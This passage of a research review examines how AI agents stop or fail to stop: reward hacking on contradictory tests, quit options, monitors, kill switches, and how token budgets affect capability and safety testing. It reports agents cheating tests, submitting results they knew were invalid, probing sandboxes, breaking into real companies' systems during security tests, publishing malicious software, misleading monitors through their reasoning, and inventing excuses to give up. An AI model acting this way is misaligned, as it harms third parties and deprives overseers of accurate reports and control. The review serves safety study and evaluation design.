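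The models behaved quite differently as agents than they had in the dilemmas. Ozer and Nti gave five of them 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, although it had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas, and Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 69% and 65%. Neither repeated failure nor a threat of shutdown had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. This part of the study did not test time pressure.

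After one sentence was added telling the agent to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, the agent cheated in none of 280 further runs. The original instructions had asked for code that met the specification but also said that the task would be accepted only when all tests passed, so much of the cheating may have come from these conflicting demands.

Instructions help less when the agent has already identified the shortcut as wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which offers agents optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, 57.1% of runs by seven agents involved reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had identified as invalid. METR found a similar pattern in 2025. In the figures Rogero reproduces from its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a model cheated in 80% of attempts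 with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only the methods the designer had probably intended.

The agents cheated at these high rates even without time pressure. A generous time limit therefore doesn't ensure honest work if a shortcut is easy and the grading rewards it.

### Limits the agent can see and limits it can't

An agent that knows its limit can plan around it, but knowing the limit may also make it more likely to take a shortcut. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies keeps the task and limit the same and varies only whether the agent is told the limit.

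A model can assume it has a limit even when the limit is hidden. Thaman's general instructions to the agents didn't mention the 15-minute limit, but in one run DeepSeek-R1-Zero referred to "time constraints" in its reasoning when it invented plausible results for a model it hadn't trained.

An agent can also discover a hidden limit by running into it. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning during training, taken from a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues on monitoring such reasoning. The model wrote "Still timeouts" and then decided to skip the computation in a way the tests wouldn't detect. The limit was probably on how long the program could run, but it gave the model a reason to take a shortcut as soon as the model noticed it.

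Jiang and Tang tried to hide the signs of pressure by separating the part of the agent that plans from the part that receives error messages and urgent requests. Under high pressure, this raised the share of rules followed from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o and from 32.8% to 35.4% for Qwen3-32B. All three still followed fewer rules than under low pressure. The separation hid failing tools as well as urgency, so hiding a deadline alone could have an even smaller effect.

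The bias towards quick solutions also remains when the limit is hidden from the agent. In the login example, the 8-minute limit rules out most honest repairs whether or not the agent knows about it. Announcing the limit could improve the outcome if the agent works faster, or worsen it if the agent deletes the tests more often.

To measure the two effects separately, researchers could first tell agents about a tight limit without enforcing it, which would show how the knowledge changes their behaviour. They could then enforce the same limit without announcing it, which would show which solutions it cuts off. They would have to count shortcuts as a share of all runs and as a share of passing runs, because a limit can raise the second figure without changing the first.

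Until someone runs such a test, the choice depends mostly on what an interrupted run leaves behind. An agent that doesn't know its limit may stop with the login code half edited. An agent that knows it has two minutes left could restore the old file and report that the repair is unfinished, or it could delete the tests and report success. It has little reason to choose the honest report if the grading counts an unfinished repair as a failure.

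## What happens when an agent may stop itself, or is stopped from outside?

With a quit option, an agent working on the login job could report that the tests contradict the specification and leave the decision to the programmer. This option works only if the agent sees a reason to stop. If the agent keeps going when it shouldn't, a person or monitoring program that detects the problem in time can still halt it.

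### Permission to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models as agents on 144 simulated tasks involving things like bank transfers, medical records and smart locks. The users in these tasks mean no harm but leave out something important. For example, one user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a house, but the agent can't be sure it has found the right Alice Smith. A language model simulated the tools and set up each situation to make mistakes likely.

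Each model ran under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling the agents when to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Results varied widely between models.

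| Model | Safety, quitting not mentioned | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, quitting not mentioned | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Tasks quit when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 2% |
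| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Apart from Qwen 3 8B, the open models (those anyone can download) quit fewer than 9% of tasks even when told to, and their safety hardly improved.

GPT-5 was nearly as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet and almost twice as helpful, although it quit far less often. A high quit rate is therefore a poor measure of safety. An agent that can infer what the user left out, or find a harmless way to proceed, has less need to quit.

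Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act", which permission to quit doesn't overcome on its own. But their third set of instructions also told the agents to think about consequences, and no group of agents got that advice without the option to quit. Some of the gain may therefore come from greater care on tasks that the agents finished. When Llama 3.3 70B was only given permission to quit, it never did, yet its safety score rose by 0.10. When it was also told when to quit, it quit 2% of the tasks and its score rose by 0.12. Even if each exit had turned a score of 0 into a 3, the exits would explain only about half of that gain, and the rest came from the wording or from chance.

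### Was the extra safety almost free?

The average loss of 0.03 in helpfulness includes many models that seldom quit. Five models quit more than a quarter of the tasks when told to, and on average their safety rose by 0.73 and their helpfulness fell by 0.15. GPT-4o lost 0.31, more than a quarter of its helpfulness. Six of the other seven models became slightly more helpful, which pulled the average loss close to zero.

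The gain in safety seems worth even a 0.15 loss in helpfulness, though these tasks favoured quitting. Before the researchers mentioned quitting, the models' helpfulness averaged only 1.0 out of 3, so agents often had little helpfulness to lose by giving up.

The study also included no ordinary tasks, so it can't show how often the agents would have quit work they could have finished safely. An agent that took its instructions literally might quit almost any task, since nobody can be certain that a change to login code, for example, will have no negative consequences.

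For example, suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 jobs are as risky as the ones in the study. The agent quits 72% of those, or about 14, and 5% of the other 980, or 49. More than three-quarters of its roughly 63 exits would then interrupt work it could have completed. A person who sees mostly needless exits might start sending the agent back to work without reading its reasons.

The grading is another weak point. Qwen3-32B was both the grader and one of the tested models. It gave itself one of the lower safety scores, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself, but it may have given too much credit to agents that explained their caution well. The gains of Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o are probably too large to be entirely due to such generous grading. Differences of 0.1 between models or instructions deserve little weight.

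### Coding tasks that only a cheat can pass

Quitting is easier to judge when no honest solution exists. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written specification. In one problem, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test expects 3. Other problems have two tests that require different results from the same code. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated.

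The more realistic set has 349 problems from real software projects. The agents could read and edit the test files, although their instructions forbade editing them. They could submit up to ten times, and after each failed submission they learned which tests had failed.

Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate on the original, solvable problems from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many problems are impossible. If 5 in 100 are, the extra submissions add almost three passes and 0.25 cases of cheating per 100 problems. The added passes and added cases of cheating are equal only when three in eight problems are impossible.

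Some of the passes on solvable problems also came from cheating. Zhong and colleagues read some of the solutions that a monitor had flagged on those problems and found that most of them cheated.

A search that ends only when the tests pass has the unreachable threshold described earlier, so the researchers gave the agents another way to stop. An agent could submit a set phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run at once. On the version with contradictory tests, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of the problems. The option only slightly lowered performance on the solvable problems.

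The agents' instructions had already told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. But the surrounding program gave them feedback and another turn after every failed submission, so explaining the flaw didn't end the run. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of these problems with loose instructions, 54% with strict ones, and 9% with strict instructions and a way to end the run. On a separate set of short programming puzzles, better instructions alone cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of them.

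Offering the exit only on hard tasks could miss some cheating, because Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier problems. Thaman's agents, however, used more exploits on harder tasks. The difference may come from how much work the shortcuts take. Thaman's harder tasks required more honest work, but the shortcut stayed short. In a large software project, even cheating may require the agent to understand much of the code first.

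These percentages are a poor guide to any particular model now in use. Ozer and Nti tested 2026 models on similar contradictions and found cheating rates that ranged from 0% to 86% of runs, depending on the model.

### Four incidents and how they ended

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. It described three in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and added the fourth in September, when it published a longer assessment. All four happened during security tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

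The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The table shows how they ended. Four of the runs were by Opus 4.7, and the table covers only the one Anthropic examined most closely.

| Model | What ended the attack or the run |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The run used up its token budget, after the model had tried eight times to abort |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The real company's system stopped responding |
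| Claude Mythos 5 | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |

No person or monitor intervened. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* adds that the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

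The early version of Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a stopping rule that failed. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that it could no longer solve the task. It used a command meant to abort the task, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. The model then looked for other ways to reach the target and got into a third party's system, trying to give up seven more times along the way.

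The model doesn't seem to have tried to stop in order to protect the third party. Its written reasoning contained no doubts about whether it had permission to enter those systems. A working abort command would probably still have prevented the harm, because the model first tried to use it before it had left its assigned task. A quit option can therefore prevent harm that the agent hasn't foreseen, as long as it lets the agent leave a task that can't succeed.

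The problem with the internal research model arose because its run had a longer time limit than the target machine, which was set to shut down after 24 hours. Once the target was gone, the model searched for it elsewhere and reached the open internet.

Anthropic later replayed this run from several points with a working way to quit. It told the model that if the test environment had failed, it could use a command to end the task without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered that its target was gone. In replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet it could see was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

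This is the best evidence here on how a 2026 model uses a quit option, though it comes from one model and one situation. The difference between the two starting points suggests that an agent should be able to quit as soon as the task becomes impossible, before it has found another approach. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before a run that the task is solvable in principle, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

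### Stopping an action without stopping the search

In the original run, the internal research model eventually stopped its attack without any prompting, which Anthropic's July report treated as a reason for cautious optimism. The replays in the September assessment make the stop look more like luck. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays that started from the moment when it had recognised the real company.

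Anthropic can't tell whether a model with such a low rate would have stopped soon afterwards. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. But if whatever kept it going persisted, it might have continued indefinitely.

Telling a model to stop worked better, but the effect faded quickly. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

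| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. A rule at the start of a run might therefore have little effect hundreds of actions later. The replays don't quite show this, because each one began with a long record of the model already breaking the rule. A model that had read the rule first might never have built that record.

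The model's behaviour also depended on the kind of message it received. In replays of the Opus 4.7 run, the model acted against the real company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already believed it was. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a direct message from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero.

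An agent can also give up one target but continue the task. When Anthropic showed the internal research model only clear evidence that it was on the real internet, the model attacked none of the systems there, but in every replay it looked for other targets that might be simulated. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

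A designer who wants the whole run to end therefore has to give the agent a way to end it, rather than rely on prohibiting particular actions. Anthropic's advice to testers still includes prohibitions, but it recommends wording them as instructions. For example, "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to work, when "You do not have internet access" would be false.

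### Training models to accept failure

Developers can also train a model to stop. Anthropic builds training tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic had a few early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and it trained the model both with and without them. Training for the version without them also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. That version did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the version without them.

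Anthropic now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake and no longer believes they were particularly responsible for the laziness. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midway point with a wider range of such tasks. It then scored how strongly the model argued away evidence or rules that stood in its way, from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The new version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

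The worry about laziness had some basis, because giving up can be a shortcut too. Anthropic searched the training runs of Mythos 5 for cases in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 18.6% of the cases it found, the model had invented an excuse to give up, for instance by declaring a task impossible after doubting that conclusion. Such excuses appeared in well under 1% of all training episodes, but they would presumably become more common if developers rewarded quitting without checking whether the task was really impossible. Requiring the model to give a valid reason, as Anthropic did in its replays, is one way to limit this if somebody checks the reason.

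More recent models were better at accepting that they couldn't finish. Anthropic ran simulated coding and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The improvement was proportionally smaller in a simulated version of the security test, which had no solution inside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

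The program that ran these simulations was meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in normal use are probably lower. The two newer models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that the environment was fake.

### Blocking one action or ending the run

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors running tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

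The company's coding product has a gentler control called auto mode. It blocks actions that look dangerous and tells the agent why, but lets the agent keep running. After three blocked actions in a row, it asks the user what to do. Anthropic checked how auto mode would have handled the incidents, using a limited number of replays to see what each model did after a block.

| Model | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block |
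|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar and got blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real system but kept gathering information |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic thinks auto mode would have stopped the first two. It might not have stopped the internal research model, whose actions looked like a normal security exercise.

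Ending a run when a monitor detects a harmful attempt can prevent more harm than only blocking that attempt. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful attempts, and a persistent agent makes up to ten different ones, each of which would succeed if missed. If the monitor only blocks what it catches, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 65%. If the first detection ends the run, the agent can succeed only when the monitor misses its first attempt, which happens 10% of the time.

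The calculation treats the monitor's misses as independent, so it understates how well blocking works if the agent keeps repeating the same trick. A false alarm also does more harm when it ends the run, since that can waste a day of work, whereas wrongly blocking one action may delay the agent by only a minute.

Either control depends on how well it detects problems, and a model's explanations can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran another monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given the model's written reasoning and about 50% without it. The reasoning had led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, since the same monitor caught the internal research model only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

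Zhong and colleagues had seen a similar problem in code. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger software problems. In one case a monitor missed, the agent had justified its cheat as keeping the program compatible with older code.

Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. It built them with those incidents in mind, so this result doesn't show how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour. Anthropic also changed the version it uses during training, to avoid rewarding models for evading the monitors.

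### Thirty-five seconds after the decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for the stages of research, internal use and public release. Models in training have no internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

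OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that a central system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), a monitoring program sends the job's identification number to the central system, which marks the job as terminated. When the job next requests model output, which an agent needs for every action, the server checks its permission and refuses. The delay arises because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. OpenAI wants to make halts immediate.

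The system also refuses all requests if it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. Engineers call this failing closed. The broken abort command in the Opus 4.6 run failed the opposite way and left the model running. A drawback of failing closed is that a fault in the central system can interrupt every job that depends on it, including harmless ones.

Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the runs in Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions over a run of 10 to 34 hours, or one every 19 to 65 seconds, so a 35-second delay would have allowed about two more on average, at most. A faster agent could do more, and a single action can be enough to delete a database. But the delay begins only when a person or program decides to intervene, and in those incidents nobody did so during the run, so removing the delay would have made no difference. A monitor that raised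 the alarm an hour into the run could have prevented most of the harm.

Cutting off the model's output also doesn't remove what the agent has already released. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed online for up to an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Halting the model during that time would have kept it from using what the package sent back, but the package would have stayed online until the site's security systems removed it.

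## What does stopping early cost in capability?

With a checker that never makes a mistake, another attempt can only help, so every cap on the search gives up some solutions. If one attempt solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts solves it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a task that one attempt solves 2% of the time, 10 attempts succeed 18% of the time and 100 succeed 87%.

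The curve for a single task flattens once $n$ is a few times $1/p$, but the curve for a mixed set of tasks can keep rising for much longer. For example, a set might contain four equally large groups of tasks, with success rates per attempt of 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%. One attempt per task solves 14% of the whole set, 10 attempts solve 36%, 100 solve 61% and 1,000 solve 85%. Each tenfold increase adds between 22 and 25 percentage points because it brings another group within reach, so there is no obvious place to stop.

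### When does a cap keep the good plans?

With an imperfect checker, a cap on samples cuts off exploits as well as good plans, and its effect depends on which are more common. If an excellent unusual plan turns up once in 100 samples and an exploit once in 1,000, a search capped at 100 samples has a 63% chance of finding the plan and a 9.5% chance of finding an exploit. If the rates are reversed, so are these chances, and the cap is more likely to exclude the excellent plan than the exploit.

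The exploit usually wins if both turn up. The table assumes that it always does, and that the excellent plan outscores everything else.

| Cap | Excellent plans more common: search picks the excellent plan | Excellent plans more common: search picks an exploit | Exploits more common: search picks the excellent plan | Exploits more common: search picks an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.9% | 9.6% |
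| 100 | 57% | 9.5% | 3.5% | 63% |
| 240 | 72% | 21% | 1.9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

If a candidate is an excellent plan with probability $g$ and an exploit with probability $e$, the cap that gives the excellent plan its best chance is about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{g} \ln \frac{g+e}{e}$$

The best cap is 240 in the first case and 95 in the second. But in the second case, even with that cap, the search returns the excellent plan only 3.5% of the time. Making exploits ten times rarer would raise this to 25%, with the best cap then about 700.

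The second case is probably more typical of hard tasks, where good plans are rarer but the shortcuts may be as easy as ever. A large budget would otherwise be most useful on these same tasks.

### Where do the curves flatten?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed measurements of how agents' success depends on their budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. The agents could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that it had been saved.

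The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the top of the range typical of published tests. The fourth column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, since the budget ranges differ so much.

| Test | Tokens per run | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
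| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | One of six without feedback |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if, at the end of the budget, it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, HealthBench flattens within 16,000 tokens, and SWE-Bench Pro is nearly flat by 30 million. TerminalBench is far from flat, and its gain looks small only because it is measured from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, an increase of 37%. The FrontierMath result comes from 12 problems, and its margin of error is almost as large as the gain.

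These curves can't fall, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates dropped on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved on to a worse one. The curves therefore show what an agent can find with a given budget, which may be better than what it would submit as its one answer.

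Most runs also ended before using up their tokens. A separate model stopped a run after three equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on every test except TerminalBench, where about a third used up their tokens. A larger token budget helps little if a model keeps giving the same answer.

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting repeatedly added 25 points when the agent learned whether it was right and 9 points without that feedback. Much of the capability lost to a cap is therefore available only to someone with a reliable checker.

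How much a cap reduces capability also depends on whether it limits the length of each attempt or the number of attempts. The researchers compared one long run with ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs did better once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did better only at 23 to 30 million tokens, presumably because an agent has to read a lot of code before it can repair anything. In the login job, a tight limit on the length of each attempt would therefore reduce capability more than a limit on the number of attempts.

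### Cyber tasks and research tasks

The gains from a larger token budget last longest in cybersecurity, where an agent can usually see whether an attack has worked. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues use, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

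A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, gives a reason for the steady rise. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do the task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

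Newer results on machine learning research also show no flattening as budgets grow. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models as Tests Expose Monitoring* (2026) reports on FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents 12 hours and a wallet to spend on computing and data. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with a $10 wallet, 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200, a gain of about three points each time the money doubled. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained only about one point per doubling, so the same spending cap lowers the stronger model's score more.

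joelbkr reports in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* that the best score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, kept improving as researchers added attempts, although single attempts levelled off over time. The METR researchers had expected an early plateau. Agents on RE-Bench can usually see their score as they work, which makes it easy to keep the best attempt. AISI notes that other METR results suggest the gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

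### What a low-budget safety test misses

A safety test that stops early can make a dangerous ability look absent. If a model can carry out an attack in 2% of attempts, a tester who runs ten attempts will see no success 82% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed at least once.

Longer attempts have a similar effect. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, meaning the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one other recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Progress over the past year also appears faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper.

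The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to another AISI post on the same tests. In a counterexample from that post, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. Once tasks are easy for a model, a small token budget barely lowers its score, but the test no longer shows how much more the model could do.

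Readers often can't tell how much capability a published score misses, because the source doesn't report the limits the agent ran under. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on the five main tests in their study, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards. They found that 69% gave no token limit and 46% didn't report how many submissions the agent was allowed.

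A capped test can accurately measure how a model performs in a product that enforces the same cap. It is a much less reliable guide to what someone could do with the model uncapped, which falling token prices make affordable for more people. A tester who can't pay for the largest budget can run several smaller ones and check whether the success rate is still rising at the highest of them.

### Agents that stop too soon

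A generous limit doesn't help if the agent stops long before reaching it. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model. Joelbkr reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's coding models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. This correlation doesn't prove that the extra hours would have helped, since better agents may find more to do.

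In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports that, during training and testing, large coding agents reasoned about which tests a grader would probably run, wrote a few easy tests of their own, and declared the task finished when those passed. In the login job, an agent might test that one wrong password is refused and stop there, without trying an expired account or an empty password.

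Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agent guesses how thorough the grader will be and does just enough to pass the check it expects, without tampering with anything or hard-coding an answer. A monitor looking for cheating may therefore miss it. Fu reports that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, but this is a practitioner's observation with no rates given.

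In Fu's experience, a crude loop that forces the agent to continue helped a lot. The repeated submissions in McFadyen's study roughly indicate how much such a loop could recover. Without any feedback, continuing after the first submission raised success by 5 points on FrontierMath, 8 on TerminalBench, 9 on Humanity's Last Exam and 13 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. These figures are upper limits, since they count a correct answer even if the agent later replaced it.

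The number of submissions needed to get 90% of the improvement varied by benchmark. It was three or four on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench it was 14 without feedback and 5 with it. A loop that always forces three more attempts would be enough for some tasks but would stop too early on others.

Forcing an agent to continue can also make it search for too long. On HealthBench, medical answers got worse after a good one, and the agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* kept consulting a failing source until their budget ran out. A search agent has to decide both whether its evidence is sufficient and whether more searching could improve it, and requiring a minimum number of steps doesn't resolve either question. Permission to quit gives the agent another way to stop early, though it reduced helpfulness only slightly on average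 in the study by Bonagiri and colleagues.

### Spending the budget where it helps

An adaptive rule can recover some of the lost capability by stopping early on easy problems, which leaves more of the budget for hard ones. One common method asks a model the same question many times, usually a fixed number, and returns the most frequent answer. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) instead proposes stopping once the leading answer is probably the one the model would give most often in the long run.

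The simplest case has only two possible answers. If the model gives its more common answer with probability $p$, and the rule may be wrong with probability $\delta$, it stops when the leading answer is ahead by at least

$$\frac{\ln\left((1-\delta)/\delta\right)}{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)}$$

samples, rounded up. To be 95% sure, the rule needs a lead of two if $p$ is 90%, four if it is 70%, and eight if it is 60%. So a model that nearly always gives the same answer needs very few samples.

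$p$ is unknown for a new question, so the program takes a Bayesian approach, using earlier questions to estimate how concentrated the model's answers tend to be. The exact calculation is very slow when there are many possible answers, because it has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the model's true ranking. The researchers prove that counting the top two answers separately and grouping the rest loses almost nothing when the answer frequencies are known and the rule requires near certainty before stopping.

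They used common-sense questions to compare the rule with an earlier adaptive rule that doesn't learn from past questions. The table shows the results when both rules aimed for 99% certainty.

| Model | Samples, earlier rule | Samples, Bayesian rule | Saving | Correct answers, earlier rule | Correct answers, Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.0 | 6.2 | 23% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
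| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 5.1 | 32% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12.0 | 9.1 | 24% | 90.0% | 89.3% |

With a 95% target, the Bayesian rule stopped after one sample for two of the three models, because their first answer to earlier questions had usually been their most common one. This cut the number of samples by about 80% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models are from 2024, and the test replayed recorded answers, so the percentages may differ for current systems. The rule may also stop too soon if a new kind of question is much harder than the earlier ones.

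The savings are similar to the 15% to 35% that Kalayci and colleagues got from their version of Pandora's box. Neither method lets a model solve anything new. On the common-sense questions, the models' most common answer was right only about 88% of the time, and more sampling can't fix the rest. Voting is also conservative in the sense used here, because a rare answer will practically never win, whether it's an exploit that turns up once in 1,000 samples or a brilliant answer that turns up once in 100.

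For long agent runs, AISI describes Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the cap is very low, because almost no runs succeed, and it rises again at high caps because runs that won't succeed continue for longer. The cap with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants many tasks done cheaply.

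The cap with the lowest cost per success can be a poor one for measuring what a model can do. In a hypothetical example, runs capped at 10 million tokens cost $2 on average and succeed 20% of the time, or $10 per success. Runs capped at 50 million cost $10 and succeed 40% of the time, or $25 per success. A company with thousands of routine jobs would choose the lower cap. But runs with the higher cap solve tasks that runs with the lower one may never solve, and an attacker who needs to solve only one of those tasks might be willing to pay $25.

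### Does cheaper computing lead to higher limits?

If success keeps rising with the budget, cheaper tokens justify a higher limit, just as a lower cost per draw raises the threshold in Weitzman's rule. On the FrontierML figures, increasing the budget from $50 to $200 raises Opus 5.5's score by about six points, which is well worth the extra $150 to a customer for whom a small improvement is worth thousands of dollars.

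Companies that sell AI models also have a reason to reduce the computing each task uses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) advertises better results with fewer output tokens, so that customers can do more within their usage limits. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) compares the two models with competitors on the same work and finds that both now reason unusually little, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were about average. micjm interprets this as cost saving.

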